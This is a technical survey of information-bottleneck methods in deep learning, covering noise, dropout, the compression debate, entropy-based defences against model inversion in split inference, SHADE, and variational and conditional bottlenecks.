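Adding noise to the representation makes I(X;Z) finite and lets it vary smoothly with the weights. With uniform noise, as in the earlier example of cats and dogs, the information stays at 1 bit while the two outputs are further apart than the width of the noise, then falls gradually as they move closer. With Gaussian noise, the gradient never reaches zero, but it becomes tiny once the outputs are many standard deviations apart. Weak noise in a wide layer can therefore leave I(X;Z) close to log N for a dataset of N examples, with almost no gradient for training to follow.

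The effect of scale is easiest to see in a single unit whose activations are normally distributed with standard deviation s. If the network adds normal noise with standard deviation 0.1, subtracting the entropy of the noise from the entropy of the noisy output gives

I(X;Z) = ½ log₂(1 + s²/0.01).

Without the noise, the differential entropy of the same unit is ½ log₂(2πe s²).

| Standard deviation of the signal | I(X;Z) with noise (bits) | h(Z) without noise (bits) |
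|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6.64 | 5.37 |
| 1 | 3.33 | 2.05 |
| 0.5 | 2.35 | 1.05 |
| 0.1 | 0.50 | −1.27 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | −4.60 |

Halving the signal from 1 to 0.5 lowers the information from 3.33 to 2.35 bits and the noiseless entropy by exactly 1 bit. The two fall by almost the same amount while the signal is much larger than the noise. Once the signal is smaller than the noise, the information levels off at zero while the noiseless entropy keeps falling. The entropy of the noisy output also levels off, at the entropy of the noise, so the noise also removes the unlimited reward for shrinking the signal.

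Adding noise works only if the network processes the noisy activations. Some methods add noise only when they calculate the penalty, and pass the clean activations to the next layer. The network can then shrink its signal to 0.01, which brings the penalty down to 0.01 bits, and scale the clean activations back up without losing information. Amjad and Geiger warn about this in a footnote, and recommend adapting the noise to the statistics of the representation so that rescaling alone cannot lower the penalty.

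Noise inside the network limits information only if something also limits the activations, such as a fixed variance or a penalty on I(X;Z) itself. Suppose a designer adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to a unit whose signal has a standard deviation of 1, expecting the unit to carry at most 3.33 bits. If the scale of the activations is free, training can enlarge the signal to 10 and get 6.64 bits through, and every further factor of ten adds another 3.3 bits. Kolchinsky and colleagues trained an MNIST network with a two-unit bottleneck and noise with a standard deviation of 1 in each unit. Without a penalty on information, the bottleneck carried about 8 nats (11.5 bits) about the image. By the formula for normal signals, that requires activations with a standard deviation of about 55 in each unit.

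### Dropout

Many networks already contain noise during training because they use dropout, which multiplies each activation by a random number. In the standard version that number is 0 or 1, so each unit is either off or on. In *Information Plane Analysis for Dropout Neural Networks*, Adilova, Geiger and Fischer (2023) prove that this kind of dropout leaves I(X;Z) infinite. With ten units that each stay on half the time, all ten stay on in an average of one pass out of 1,024. In that pass Z is the noiseless representation, which has infinite information about X, so the average over all passes is also infinite. Not knowing which units were on can reduce the information by at most 10 bits. Other ways of choosing the units also leave the information infinite, unless dropout always cuts the layer off from the input, in which case it is zero.

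Dropout with continuous noise does make the information finite. Gaussian dropout multiplies each activation by a normal variable with mean 1. Adilova, Geiger and Fischer prove that this makes I(X;Z) finite if the input is bounded, the activation function has a limited slope and the activations are not too concentrated near zero. The last condition matters because multiplying a tiny activation by a random number adds only a tiny amount of noise. They show that ReLU networks satisfy it if the inputs lie in a bounded region and have a bounded density. *Geometric and Information Compression of Representations in Deep Learning* (Adilova, Petzka and colleagues, 2026) extends the result to smooth functions such as tanh and the sigmoid. Every layer after the dropout layer also has finite information about the input, by the data processing inequality.

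Rescaling the activations does not reduce the relative size of this multiplicative noise, because it scales the noise by the same factor. But the noise becomes additive on a logarithmic scale, so a network can still transmit more information by spreading its activations over more orders of magnitude.

h(Z) is not a substitute for I(X;Z) under Gaussian dropout, even though the distribution of the noise is fixed. For a network whose only noise is in that layer, the entropy to subtract is

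h(Z|X) = h(D) + Σ E[log₂|fᵢ(X)|],

where D is the dropout noise, fᵢ(X) is the activation of unit i before dropout, and E is the average over inputs. The second term depends on the weights. If the network halves all its activations, h(Z) and h(Z|X) both fall by 1 bit per unit, and the information does not change. A penalty on h(Z) alone would reward the halving.

### The dispute over compression

In 2017 Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby claimed that networks learn in two phases. First, I(X;Z) and I(Y;Z) both rise as the network fits the data, and then I(X;Z) falls as the network discards irrelevant detail. They said this second phase enables deep networks to generalise to new images. Their networks were deterministic, so they sorted the activations into bins, and the quantity they plotted was the binned entropy H(bin(Z)).

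Saxe and colleagues then found the second phase in networks with tanh units but not in networks with ReLU units, which generalised well without it. They also built a deep linear network that generalised without compressing, as *Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (2022) describes. The tanh and ReLU results differ because tanh flattens out near 1, so its outputs for large inputs fall into the same bin. Suppose four images give a tanh unit the inputs 1.5, 2, 2.5 and 3, and the bins divide the range from −1 to 1 into thirty equal parts. Three of the four outputs fall into the top bin and one into the bin below, which gives a binned entropy of 0.81 bits. If training doubles the weights, all four outputs fall into the top bin and the binned entropy drops to zero. The four outputs are still different, so the actual information stays at 2 bits.

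ReLU outputs have no upper limit, so larger weights tend to separate them into different fixed bins. The choice of bins also matters. *Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* describes a set-up that uses one range throughout training, set by the largest activation in any layer at any epoch. Activations that start small therefore occupy few bins and spread over more as they grow. The same work mentions an interpretation of binned information as a form of weight decay, the common penalty on large weights. This fits the sensitivity to scale, since smaller weights put a ReLU network's activations into fewer fixed bins.

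In the noisy networks of Goldfeld and colleagues, I(X;Z) is finite, and it still fell during training as images of the same class clustered together. On this account, the earlier binned measurements had detected real clustering, which researchers mistook for a loss of information. Goldfeld and colleagues also found evidence that compression might not be what makes networks generalise. Amjad and Geiger point to invertible networks, which were competitive with the best classifiers of the time even though one can reconstruct the input exactly from every hidden layer. Compression is therefore not necessary for good performance, though it may still help in other networks.

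Adilova, Geiger and Fischer found compression with Gaussian dropout in two MNIST networks and a CIFAR-10 network with 94% accuracy, although binning showed none. They suggest that the two methods may disagree because the information fell without any clustering, or because there were too few samples for binning to work. A binned estimate on N images cannot exceed log N, and in wide layers it quickly reached that limit. Their own estimates of I(X;Z) were often orders of magnitude larger than the information about the label, which led them to doubt that compression explains generalisation.

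In 2026, Adilova, Petzka and colleagues tested the link between clustering and information. They trained about 500 models with eight architectures on five datasets of images and text. For each model they compared an estimate of the information with a clustering score, which divides the spread within classes by the squared distance between class centres. A lower score means tighter clusters. In networks trained with the conditional entropy bottleneck, the rank correlation between the two was −0.75 on training data and −0.83 on test data, so models with tighter clusters tended to carry more information. In networks with Gaussian dropout, the correlation on training data was −0.46, but its sign varied between settings, with values of −0.54, 0.27 and 0.37 in three of them.

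These results are compatible with those of Goldfeld and colleagues, who followed single networks during training and kept the noise fixed. With the conditional entropy bottleneck, the noise is learned during training, and it affects the information as much as clustering does. A normally distributed cluster with a standard deviation of 1 carries 0.5 bits under noise of 1, while a cluster half as wide carries 2.35 bits under noise of 0.1. Learned noise does not explain the results for the dropout networks, whose noise variance was fixed. Adilova and colleagues suggest that how well a model generalises may influence both quantities, but they leave that for later work and caution that estimates in high dimensions depend heavily on the estimator. Tightening the clusters with a regulariser may therefore leave the information unchanged or even coincide with an increase.

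Another recent proposal, from Westphal and colleagues, changes the quantity instead of adding noise. Their bottleneck objective uses synergy, the information about the label that is available only from several features together. For example, if the label is 1 when exactly one of two random bits is 1, either bit alone gives no information about the label, but both together determine it, so the synergy is 1 bit. Their measure shows a compression phase with five activation functions, whereas the ordinary binned measure shows one only with tanh. They present it as a way to avoid infinite information. However, they also estimate it with bins, so the greater consistency across activation functions could depend partly on how the bins treat each one.

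### When the image determines the label

Noise makes the information finite but does not solve other problems with the bottleneck. Kolchinsky and colleagues describe three that arise whenever each image has only one correct label.

The first is the jump between keeping all the label information and keeping none. When the image determines the label, a representation that carries r bits about the image can carry r bits about the label, up to H(Y). Over that range the highest achievable value of the bottleneck objective is r − λr, which is linear in r, so one of the two ends, r = 0 or r = H(Y), is always optimal.

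Squaring the penalty changes the line to a curve, r − λr², which peaks at r = 1/(2λ). With two equally common classes, the best representation keeps half a bit at λ = 1 and a quarter of a bit at λ = 2. *The Convex Information Bottleneck Lagrangian* (2019) restates the failure of the ordinary penalty and includes the two edge cases. Under the ordinary penalty, all representations that carry only label information are equally good at λ = 1, and all representations that carry the full label information are equally good at λ = 0.

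In the MNIST experiments, the ordinary penalty made the representation jump to total compression at λ ≈ 0.45 instead of 1. Kolchinsky and colleagues attribute this discrepancy to practical details of the optimisation. The squared penalty produced ten clusters of digits at λ = 0.05, six at 0.2, three at 0.5 and one at 2.

The second problem is that an optimal solution may not be useful. In one run with three clusters, the digits 1 and 7 each had their own cluster and the other eight digits shared the third. Other runs with the same λ grouped the digits differently. MNIST contains roughly equal numbers of each digit, so any split into groups of eight, one and one has nearly the same score, whether or not the digits in a group look alike. The representation described earlier, which gives either the label or a blank, can score just as well.

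The third problem concerns the claim by Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby that early layers favour prediction and later layers favour compression. If a network classifies every training image correctly, its last hidden layer determines the label, so I(Y;Z) equals H(Y) there. Earlier layers must hold at least as much label information, and no layer can hold more than H(Y), so all layers hold the same amount. Later layers can therefore compress more without losing label information.

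If a small share ε of the label's behaviour is random, all three problems persist approximately, with deviations of order −ε log ε. They also persist when H(Z) replaces I(X;Z) in the objective, as in the deterministic bottleneck.

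## Is the entropy of the input given the features a sound target?

A phone or camera often has too little computing power to run a large network. In collaborative inference, also called split inference, the device runs the first few layers on an input such as a photograph and sends their output, the features, to a cloud server that runs the rest. The photograph never leaves the device, but anyone who obtains the features can try to reconstruct it, which is called a model inversion attack. *Theoretical Insights in Model Inversion Robustness and Conditional Entropy Maximization* (Xia, Yu and colleagues, 2025) proposes a defence called conditional entropy maximisation (CEM), which trains the first layers to raise h(X|Z), the uncertainty about the photograph X that remains once the features Z are known.

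### A floor under the attacker's error

The attacker might run the server or intercept the traffic. Xia and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the first layers exactly and how likely every possible image is. They score a reconstruction by its mean squared error, which is the squared difference from the original averaged over all pixel values. If pixel values range from 0 to 1, a reconstruction that is wrong by 0.1 everywhere has an error of 0.01.

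The best reconstruction by this score is the average of all images that could have produced the features, weighted by their probability. Its expected error, ξ, equals the variance that remains in the image given the features, averaged over pixel values and over features. No attacker can achieve a lower average error. The first result links ξ to the conditional entropy:

ξ ≥ exp(2h(X|Z)/d) / (2πe),

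where d is the number of pixel values and h is in nats. The proof has three steps:

1. Among all distributions with the same variances and correlations, the normal distribution has the highest entropy. The entropy of the image given the features is therefore at most that of a matching normal distribution.
2. For a fixed total variance, a normal distribution has the highest entropy when the variance is equal in every direction.
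3. The logarithm is concave, so the average of the log variance over different features is at most the log of the average variance.

Together these give h(X|Z) ≤ (d/2) log(2πe ξ), and solving for ξ gives the bound. It is exact only if the remaining uncertainty is normal, equal in all directions and the same for all features. For a single pixel whose value is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, with features that carry no information about it, the minimum error is 0.083 and the bound is 0.059.

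### From the entropy to a trainable penalty

The device adds normal noise N to its features before sending them, so Z = Ẑ + N, where Ẑ is the feature before noise. All the randomness in Z for a given image comes from N, so Z has the same information about X as about Ẑ. This gives the second result:

h(X|Z) = h(X) − I(Z;Ẑ).

Since h(X) is fixed, raising h(X|Z) is the same as lowering I(Z;Ẑ). The noise keeps this mutual information finite. Without the noise, the lower bound on the error would usually be zero. The noise distribution is also fixed, so only h(Z) has to be estimated.

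For h(Z), Xia and colleagues use a Gaussian mixture, which describes the features as k clusters, each with a normal distribution. Cluster i has a share πᵢ of the features and a covariance Cᵢ before noise, and the noise has covariance S. The third result is

I(Z;Ẑ) ≤ Σ πᵢ [ log(1/πᵢ) + ½ log( |Cᵢ + S| / |S| ) ],

where |·| is the determinant, which measures how much volume a cluster fills. The first term adds up to the entropy of the cluster labels, and the second limits the information about where a feature lies within its cluster. The sum is an upper bound because the entropy of Z cannot exceed the joint entropy of Z and its cluster label. The bound is loose when clusters overlap. For example, splitting one cluster into two identical halves adds 1 bit to the bound and nothing to the information.

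An upper bound on the information gives a lower bound on h(X|Z), and so a lower bound on the attacker's error. Minimising the third formula therefore raises that lower bound on the error, as a defence should.

Other defences can get the direction of the bound wrong. *Defense Against Prompt Inversion Attacks* (2026) protects text prompts with a bound that uses a learned probability q(x|A) of the prompt x given the activations A. The bound is the average of log q over true pairs minus its average over mismatched pairs, and a lemma presents it as an upper bound on the information for any q. But if q ignores the activations, this difference is zero, however much information the activations carry. The bound can therefore fail when q is inaccurate.

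A one-pixel example uses all three results of Xia and colleagues. Suppose X is normal with variance 1, and the device sends Z, which is X plus normal noise with variance 0.25. A single cluster describes Z exactly, so the mutual information is ½ log₂(1.25/0.25) = 1.16 bits. Since h(X) is 2.05 bits, h(X|Z) is 0.89 bits, or 0.61 nats, and the lower bound on the attacker's mean squared error is exp(1.23)/(2πe) = 0.2. The attacker's best estimate of X is 0.8Z, and its mean squared error is also 0.2, so the bound is exact here.

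### Training with the penalty

CEM adds the mixture formula to the loss of an existing defence:

loss = L_D + λ L_C,

where L_D is the loss of the existing defence, including its classification loss, and L_C is the upper bound on I(Z;Ẑ). The device's layers and the server's layers train together. At the start of each pass through the training data, the algorithm computes noisy features for every training image and fits the mixture to them. For each batch it then assigns every feature to the cluster with the nearest centre, updates the clusters' shares and covariances, computes both losses and adjusts the weights. A batch changes a cluster's covariance only in proportion to the share of the cluster's images that it contains.

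In most experiments λ is 16, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.025, and there are three clusters per class, or 30 for CIFAR-10. If a single feature has a standard deviation of 0.1 within its cluster, the second term of the penalty is 2.04 bits. Halving that spread reduces the term to 1.16 bits. The formula does not include the distances between cluster centres, so the penalty tightens clusters without directly pushing them together, which may explain why it reduces accuracy so little. In the ideal case Xia and colleagues describe, the features contain only the class label, and an attacker could reconstruct nothing better than the average image of the class.

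Xia and colleagues assume that the features follow a Gaussian mixture, but the formula is an upper bound for clusters of any shape if their shares and covariances are correct, because a normal distribution has at least as much entropy as any other distribution with the same covariance. The covariances are harder to estimate than the shares. CIFAR-10 has only about 1,700 training images per cluster, and an estimate from so few examples can miss directions in which a cluster of high-dimensional features varies. The covariances also lag behind the network, because most of each estimate dates from the start of the pass. The computed penalty can therefore be lower than the true information.

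### The measured gains

Xia and colleagues added CEM to seven existing defences. One is a narrow bottleneck layer, which the other six also contain. Two more remove information, DistCorr by reducing the statistical dependence between image and features, and the other by dropout. ResSFL and PATROL train against a simulated attacker, and the last two add noise. On CIFAR-10 and the face dataset FaceScrub, the device ran the first two convolutional layers of a VGG11 network. The attackers had the trained network and all its training images, and trained either a decoder or a generative adversarial network (GAN) to turn features back into images. A GAN learns to produce images that a second network cannot distinguish from real ones.

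The table gives the decoder's error on new images, multiplied by 1,000. Higher values mean better protection.

| Defence | CIFAR-10, without CEM | CIFAR-10, with CEM | FaceScrub, without CEM | FaceScrub, with CEM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bottleneck | 4.1 | 5.8 | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| DistCorr | 8.2 | 9.3 | 3.8 | 4.7 |
| Dropout | 10.4 | 13.4 | 5.2 | 7.4 |
| PATROL | 29.3 | 33.5 | 11.8 | 18.5 |
| ResSFL | 24.0 | 25.1 | 11.2 | 14.8 |
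| Noise_Nopeek | 15.9 | 17.4 | 5.2 | 7.5 |
| Noise_ARL | 33.6 | 35.5 | 15.5 | 21.1 |

CEM raised the error on CIFAR-10 by 24.0% for training images and 12.9% for new images, averaged over both attackers. On FaceScrub the increases were 48.2% and 40.1%, and on TinyImageNet, with a different network, they were 19.4% and 17.7%. Mean accuracy hardly changed, from 88.91% to 88.92% on CIFAR-10 and from 81.26% to 81.38% on FaceScrub.

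All fourteen comparisons in the table favour CEM, but the choice of underlying defence matters more. On CIFAR-10, Noise_ARL without CEM has almost six times the error of the bottleneck with CEM. The gain from CEM ranges from 5% for ResSFL to 41% for the bottleneck. In another test with Noise_ARL, Xia and colleagues varied both λ and the noise, and the trade-off between accuracy and error improved as λ rose from 0 to 16. This suggests that the penalty has an effect beyond that of the noise.

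They also trained networks with noise variances from 0.01 to 0.3 and found that the decoder's error rose roughly exponentially with their estimate of h(X|Z). This fits the first result, although more noise makes reconstruction harder whether or not the entropy bound is tight.

The size of the gain can depend heavily on the attacker. On CIFAR-100, adding CEM to the bottleneck raised the decoder's error on new images about eightfold, from 0.0007 to 0.0059, but raised the GAN's error only 2.5-fold, from 0.0008 to 0.0020.

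### What the theorem can guarantee

Calculating a number from the first result requires h(X), the entropy of the whole distribution of images. Nobody can compute it, so Xia and colleagues substitute a chosen constant and call their values relative. Differences between networks are still meaningful. For a CIFAR-10 image with 3,072 pixel values, the floor doubles for every 1,536 bits that a defence removes from I(Z;Ẑ). But without h(X), we can't tell whether it doubles from 0.01 to 0.02 or from one millionth to two millionths.

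We don't need the exact value of h(X) to see that the theorem is too weak to guarantee the errors in the experiments. With CEM, the decoder's average error on new CIFAR-10 images was 0.02. For the theorem's lower bound to reach 0.02, the attacker would have to be left with at least 7.2 bits of uncertainty about every 8-bit pixel value. Lossless formats such as PNG usually store a photograph in fewer bits per value than that, so even someone who has never seen the features has less uncertainty. The true minimum error may still be near 0.02.

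The bound is weak for natural images because they lie near a surface with far fewer dimensions than there are pixels. The bound depends on the geometric mean of the variances in different directions, whereas the error depends on their arithmetic mean. Suppose images have a variance of 9 in 20 directions and one millionth in the other 3,052. If the features carry no information, the attacker's minimum error is 0.059, but the bound is about 0.000001. If the images lie exactly on the surface, h(X) is −∞ and the bound is zero for every defence.

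Switching to the entropy of discrete pixel values avoids the −∞ but makes the formula false. If the features identify a digital photograph exactly, the discrete entropy H(X|Z) and the attacker's error are both zero, but the formula gives a minimum error of 0.059. *Partitioning for Intrinsic Model Inversion Resistance in Collaborative Inference* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) derives a different lower bound that uses discrete entropy. This bound rises as the features of each class move closer to their centre. It can guide network design, but one cannot insert it directly into the error formula of Xia and colleagues.

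The guarantee is also an average over inputs. In the one-pixel example, if the remaining variance is 0.2 for 99% of users but 0.0001 for the other 1%, the floor is still 0.185, although the features of that 1% reveal the pixel almost perfectly. The guarantee also covers only a single transmission. If the device sends the same pixel four times with fresh noise, the attacker can average the four values, and the minimum error falls from 0.2 to 0.059. A camera that sends many similar frames could leak information this way.

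Finally, mean squared error is a poor measure of whether someone can recognise a face. Raising the brightness of every pixel by 0.2 gives an error of 0.04, higher than any in the table, but the person usually remains recognisable. *InfoDecom* (Deng, Lu and Duan, 2025) treats visual recognisability as the private information, and removes the low-frequency parts of an image, which matter most to human vision, before the network processes it.

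Their method then sets the noise with a formula that does not involve h(X). Such formulas can use diagonal Fisher information leakage (dFIL), which depends on how strongly the features respond to small changes in the input. According to *Measuring and Controlling Split Layer Privacy Leakage Using Fisher Information* (2022), the average error is at least 1/dFIL for an unbiased attacker, one whose estimates are correct on average for every input. In the one-pixel example this bound is 0.25, but the attacker who multiplies the received value by 0.8 has an average error of 0.2. That attacker is biased towards the average image, as any attacker with good prior knowledge will be. The Fisher bound gives an actual number, but for a weaker class of attackers than the entropy bound covers. Deng and colleagues also note that such formulas require a lot of noise when the device runs only a few layers,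 which reduces accuracy.

### Stronger attackers

Since the theorem gives no usable number, the evidence for CEM comes from the attacks that Xia and colleagues ran. Any attack gives only an upper limit on the minimum error, and a better attack may lower that limit. Liu and colleagues improved a trained decoder by enriching the features and adding attention. This lowered its error on new CIFAR-10 images by 35% at block 40 of an IR-152 network, and by 14% at block 50, where the features mostly encode the class. Those networks did not use CEM, but the reduction at block 40 is larger than the average gain from CEM on CIFAR-10.

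Liu and colleagues recommend choosing a better place to split the network instead of adding another defence. In IR-152, reconstructions stayed accurate up to block 48 and then deteriorated sharply. Splitting such a residual network that late would require the device to hold more than 78% of the parameters. In VGG19, reconstructions deteriorated much earlier, and the device would need to hold only 2.5%. Xia and colleagues found that a split after the third convolutional layer gave much better protection than earlier splits, and that CEM helped at each of the three splits they tried.

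Attackers can also search for the image instead of training a decoder. They start with a candidate image, compute its features and adjust it until the features match the stolen ones. *Model Inversion Attacks* (2024), a survey, traces this approach to the first systematic study of attacks on collaborative inference. Many images can have similar features, so the search must also favour realistic ones. *Revisiting the Privacy Risks of Split Inference* (2025) describes how early attacks favoured smooth images, and later ones used pre-trained networks to keep the result natural.

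*DRAG* (Lei, Chen and Chen, 2025) uses Stable Diffusion, a large image generator, for this purpose. Lei and colleagues reconstructed photographs from deep layers of CLIP and DINOv2, two widely used vision networks, even when the networks had defences such as NoPeek, which Xia and colleagues include under the name DistCorr. They attacked only ten images from each of three collections and did not test CEM.

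Such an attack might reveal more about a person without lowering the mean squared error. A decoder trained on squared error tends towards the average of all plausible images, which is often blurred, whereas a generator produces one sharp, plausible image. If the generator samples that image from the correct distribution, its expected squared error is twice the minimum, or 0.4 instead of 0.2 in the one-pixel example. A defence could therefore keep the squared error high while a generator still recovers a recognisable face.

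A fair test also needs attacks that adapt to the defence. *A Privacy Study of Sparse Collaborative Inference* (2026) defines an attacker who matches whatever the device transmits, even if that is only the positions of the largest features. Smith, Torp and Breuer (2026), in *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff*, study adaptation in a related setting, where the attacker has a complete trained classifier and tries to generate recognisable faces of the people in its training set. They changed the loss of a standard attack and increased its learning rate tenfold. This raised the success rate on FaceScrub from 10.5% to 69.2% against NegLS, a defence that weakens the gradients the attack relies on, and from 39.1% to 59.0% against MID, which penalises mutual information. These numbers do not carry over to CEM, which protects individual inputs, but they are a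 reason to distrust results from a fixed set of attacks.

### Reconstruction and adversarial examples

A model can resist reconstruction without resisting adversarial examples. A reconstruction attacker tries to recover the input from the features, whereas an adversarial attacker changes the input to alter the prediction. Suppose a device sends a single bit, which is 1 if the average brightness of a photograph is above 0.5. Nobody can reconstruct the photograph from that bit. But if the average is 0.49, brightening every pixel by 0.02 flips the bit, and this change is within the usual limit of 8/255 (about 0.03) for adversarial perturbations. Conversely, a device that sends the whole photograph has no protection against reconstruction, but the server's layers may still classify it robustly. CEM does not train on perturbed inputs, and Xia and colleagues do not claim that it protects against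 them.

The two kinds of resistance may even conflict. Smith and colleagues attacked classifiers trained with and without adversarial training, and used a separate face recogniser to judge whether each reconstruction showed the right person. With a standard recogniser, the unmodified attack succeeded 82.3% of the time against an undefended network and 43.0% of the time against the network with stronger adversarial training. With an adversarially trained recogniser, the order reversed, and the same reconstructions scored 46.3% and 90.1%. They treat neither recogniser as correct, and the second may favour networks trained the way it was. But across a wider set of defences, and with the adapted attacks, more robust networks generally leaked more. They suggest that robust networks rely on features people can see, such as the shape of the eyes and mouth, and that these features also help an attacker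 reconstruct a recognisable face.

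## Can the entropy of a hidden layer be regularised in place of its mutual information with the input?

CEM is meant to raise the entropy of the photograph given the features, but during training it computes a bound on the entropy of the features. Many other methods act directly on the entropy of a hidden layer, usually to improve accuracy on new images. They all rely on I(X;Z) = H(Z) − H(Z|X), and differ mainly in how they treat H(Z|X), the variation that noise adds to the representation of a single image. Entropy can replace mutual information if the method fixes the amount of noise or subtracts its entropy. Otherwise the penalty may still improve a classifier, but it controls how spread out the activations are rather than how much information they carry.

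### SHADE and the entropy within each class

Blot, Robert and colleagues (2018), in *SHADE*, penalise H(Z|Y), the entropy of the representation given the class. For a network without noise and with a discrete representation,

I(X;Z) = H(Z) = I(Y;Z) + H(Z|Y).

The classifier needs I(Y;Z), the information about the label, but not H(Z|Y), the variation among images of the same class. A penalty on H(Z) reduces both, while a penalty on H(Z|Y) reduces only the variation within each class.

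For the four images of cats and dogs, a penalty of λH(Z) gives the useless constant code a better score than the two-code network once λ exceeds 1. With λH(Z|Y) instead, the two-code network scores 0 and the constant code still scores 1, so the two-code network has the better score however large λ is.

The two penalties are nevertheless closely related. Since H(Z|Y) = H(Z) − H(Y) + H(Y|Z),

H(Y|Z) + λ H(Z|Y) = (1 + λ) H(Y|Z) + λ H(Z) − λ H(Y).

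The last term is constant. Dividing the rest by 1 + λ gives the ordinary objective with a coefficient of λ/(1 + λ), which is always below 1. Penalising H(Z|Y) with a coefficient of 9 is therefore the same as penalising H(Z) with a coefficient of 0.9. The class-conditional penalty preserves information about the label at the optimum because the equivalent coefficient on H(Z) never reaches the range in which a constant code is optimal. Training may not find that optimum, however. In the experiments of Kolchinsky and colleagues, representations collapsed when the coefficient on H(Z) was about 0.45 instead of 1, which corresponds to a class-conditional coefficient of about 0.8.

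### How SHADE turns the entropy into a variance

Computing H(Z|Y) for a whole layer is too hard, so Blot and colleagues simplify it in several steps. They first replace the entropy of the layer with the sum of the entropies of its units. This sum is an upper bound, which is loose when units duplicate each other. For example, two identical units with 1 bit of entropy each have a joint entropy of 1 bit, but their entropies sum to 2 bits.

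A batch of training images may contain few or no examples of a given class, especially on ImageNet, a photograph collection with 1,000 classes. Blot and colleagues therefore replace the class Y with a binary variable B for each unit, which indicates whether the pattern the unit detects is present. They set the probability that the pattern is present to 1 − exp(−z) if the unit's output z is positive, and to 0 otherwise. They assume that B carries as much information about the unit's output Z as the class does, so that H(Z|Y) = H(Z|B).

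This assumption can fail when a unit's variation is irrelevant to the label, which is the variation the penalty most needs to reduce. Suppose a unit turns on for red objects, and half the cats and half the dogs wear red collars. Within each class the unit is on half the time, so H(Z|Y) is 1 bit. But B records whether the unit is on, so H(Z|B) is 0 and the penalty does not reduce the variation. In general, H(Z|B) is a lower bound on H(Z|Y), by the data processing inequality under the chain Y → B → X → Z that Blot and colleagues assume.

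The next step goes in the opposite direction. A normal distribution with the same variance gives an upper bound on the entropy:

h(Z|B) ≤ ½ ln(2πe Var(Z|B)).

Blot and colleagues then drop the logarithm and penalise the variance itself, on the grounds that the logarithm is an increasing function. That argument works for one unit but not for a sum over units. Two units with variances of 4 and 0.1 have a lower sum of logarithms than two units with variances of 1 each, but a higher sum of variances. The final penalty is

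Σ p(b|z) (z − μ_b)²,

summed over layers, units, images and both values of B, where μ_b is a moving average of the unit's output for each value of B. It costs almost nothing to compute. However, it combines an upper bound on the entropy with a lower one, so its value bounds neither H(Z|Y) nor the information.

SHADE also mixes two kinds of entropy. The argument for preserving information about the label uses discrete entropy, but the variance bounds differential entropy, which depends on scale. A network can therefore lower the SHADE penalty by shrinking its activations, without discarding any information.

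### Results with SHADE

Blot and colleagues compared SHADE with weight decay and dropout on CIFAR-10 and tuned the strength of each method separately. The table gives test accuracy in per cent.

| Architecture | No regulariser | Weight decay | Dropout | SHADE | SHADE with dropout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three-layer network | 62.38 | 62.69 | 65.37 | 66.05 | 66.12 |
| AlexNet | 83.25 | 83.54 | 85.95 | 85.45 | 86.71 |
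| ResNet | 89.84 | 91.71 | 89.94 | 92.15 | 92.03 |
| Inception | 90.97 | 91.87 | 91.11 | 93.28 | 92.51 |

Used alone, SHADE beat the better of the two older methods by 0.44 to 1.41 points on three architectures, and lost to dropout by 0.5 points on AlexNet. Blot and colleagues do not report how much the results varied over repeated runs, so the smaller differences could be due to chance.

SHADE's gains over an unregularised network were larger with little training data. It added about 6 points on CIFAR-10 with 4,000 training images, and 10 to 15 points on MNIST-M with fewer than 1,000. MNIST-M places handwritten digits on coloured and textured backgrounds that vary within each class and are irrelevant to the label, so the result fits the aim of the method.

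The ImageNet result is weaker evidence. A modified ResNet-101 had 78.51% accuracy with pre-trained weights and 80.14% after further training with SHADE. Blot and colleagues do not report results for the same further training without SHADE, so some or all of the gain may come from the extra training.

### Bottlenecks that learn their noise

SHADE assumes that H(Z|X) is zero. *Deep Variational Information Bottleneck* (Alemi, Fischer and colleagues, 2016) instead lets the network learn how much noise to add. In its method, the variational information bottleneck (VIB), the encoder draws Z from a normal distribution with a learned mean and covariance for each image. VIB treats the two entropies in h(Z) − h(Z|X) differently.

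The second entropy is easy, because a normal distribution with covariance Σ(x) has an entropy of ½ log |2πe Σ(x)|, which the method averages over images. For the first, the method would need the overall distribution of Z, a mixture with one component for every training image. *Information bottleneck through variational glasses* (2019) notes that computing this mixture may be too expensive in practice. VIB replaces it with a reference distribution r, and *Deep Variational Multivariate Information Bottleneck* (2023) uses the common choice of a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1 in every unit. The loss is

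cross-entropy + λ ( −E[log r(Z)] − h(Z|X) ).

The bracket equals the average divergence from r, the familiar upper bound on I(X;Z).

Suppose a single unit has a mean of 1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and noise with a standard deviation of 0.5. The two distributions overlap slightly, so the unit carries 0.91 bits of information about the image. The VIB penalty is 1.18 bits. All of this information concerns the label, so the penalty discourages information needed for classification.

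Fischer's conditional entropy bottleneck (CEB) uses a separate reference distribution b(z|y) for each class:

cross-entropy + λ ( −E[log b(Z|Y)] − h(Z|X) ).

The bracket is now an upper bound on I(X;Z|Y) = h(Z|Y) − h(Z|X), the information Z carries about the image beyond its class. SHADE is meant to penalise the first term, h(Z|Y), but leaves out the noise term, h(Z|X). In the one-unit example, the penalty is zero when the reference matches each class.

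*CEB Improves Model Robustness* (2020) shows that the CEB objective is equivalent to the ordinary information bottleneck before either is approximated, and calls VIB the looser approximation. In practice, the tightness depends on the reference distribution. If the representations of cats fall into two distant clusters, a single normal distribution fits them badly and the CEB penalty overstates the information.

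The evidence does not clearly favour CEB over VIB. In one test in *The Conditional Entropy Bottleneck*, networks trained on pictures of clothing were tested on detecting handwritten digits as unfamiliar. At a true positive rate of 95%, the false positive rate was 59.0% for an ordinary network, 0.1% for the CEB network, and 0.0% and 12.3% for two VIB networks.

### What became of the conditional bottleneck

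CEB is still in use. Adilova and colleagues trained many of their 2026 networks with it, and Qin, Chang and colleagues use the same idea in *Multimodal Conditional Information Bottleneck for Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection* (2025). Their detector takes features from CLIP and is designed to minimise the information about the image that remains once the class and a text description are known. The penalty they derive is similar to Fischer's. It measures the divergence between the encoder's distribution for an image and a reference distribution for its class and text.

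For numerical stability and speed, they replace that divergence in training with the squared distance between the average representation of a class and the mean of the reference. This drops h(Z|X), so the encoder can reduce its noise without any penalty. It also ignores variation within a class. Suppose a class has two pictures, with means of 5 and −5, the reference mean is 0, and both the encoder and the reference have a standard deviation of 1. The two means average to 0, so the squared distance is 0, even though Z identifies the picture almost perfectly. The original divergence would be 18 bits.

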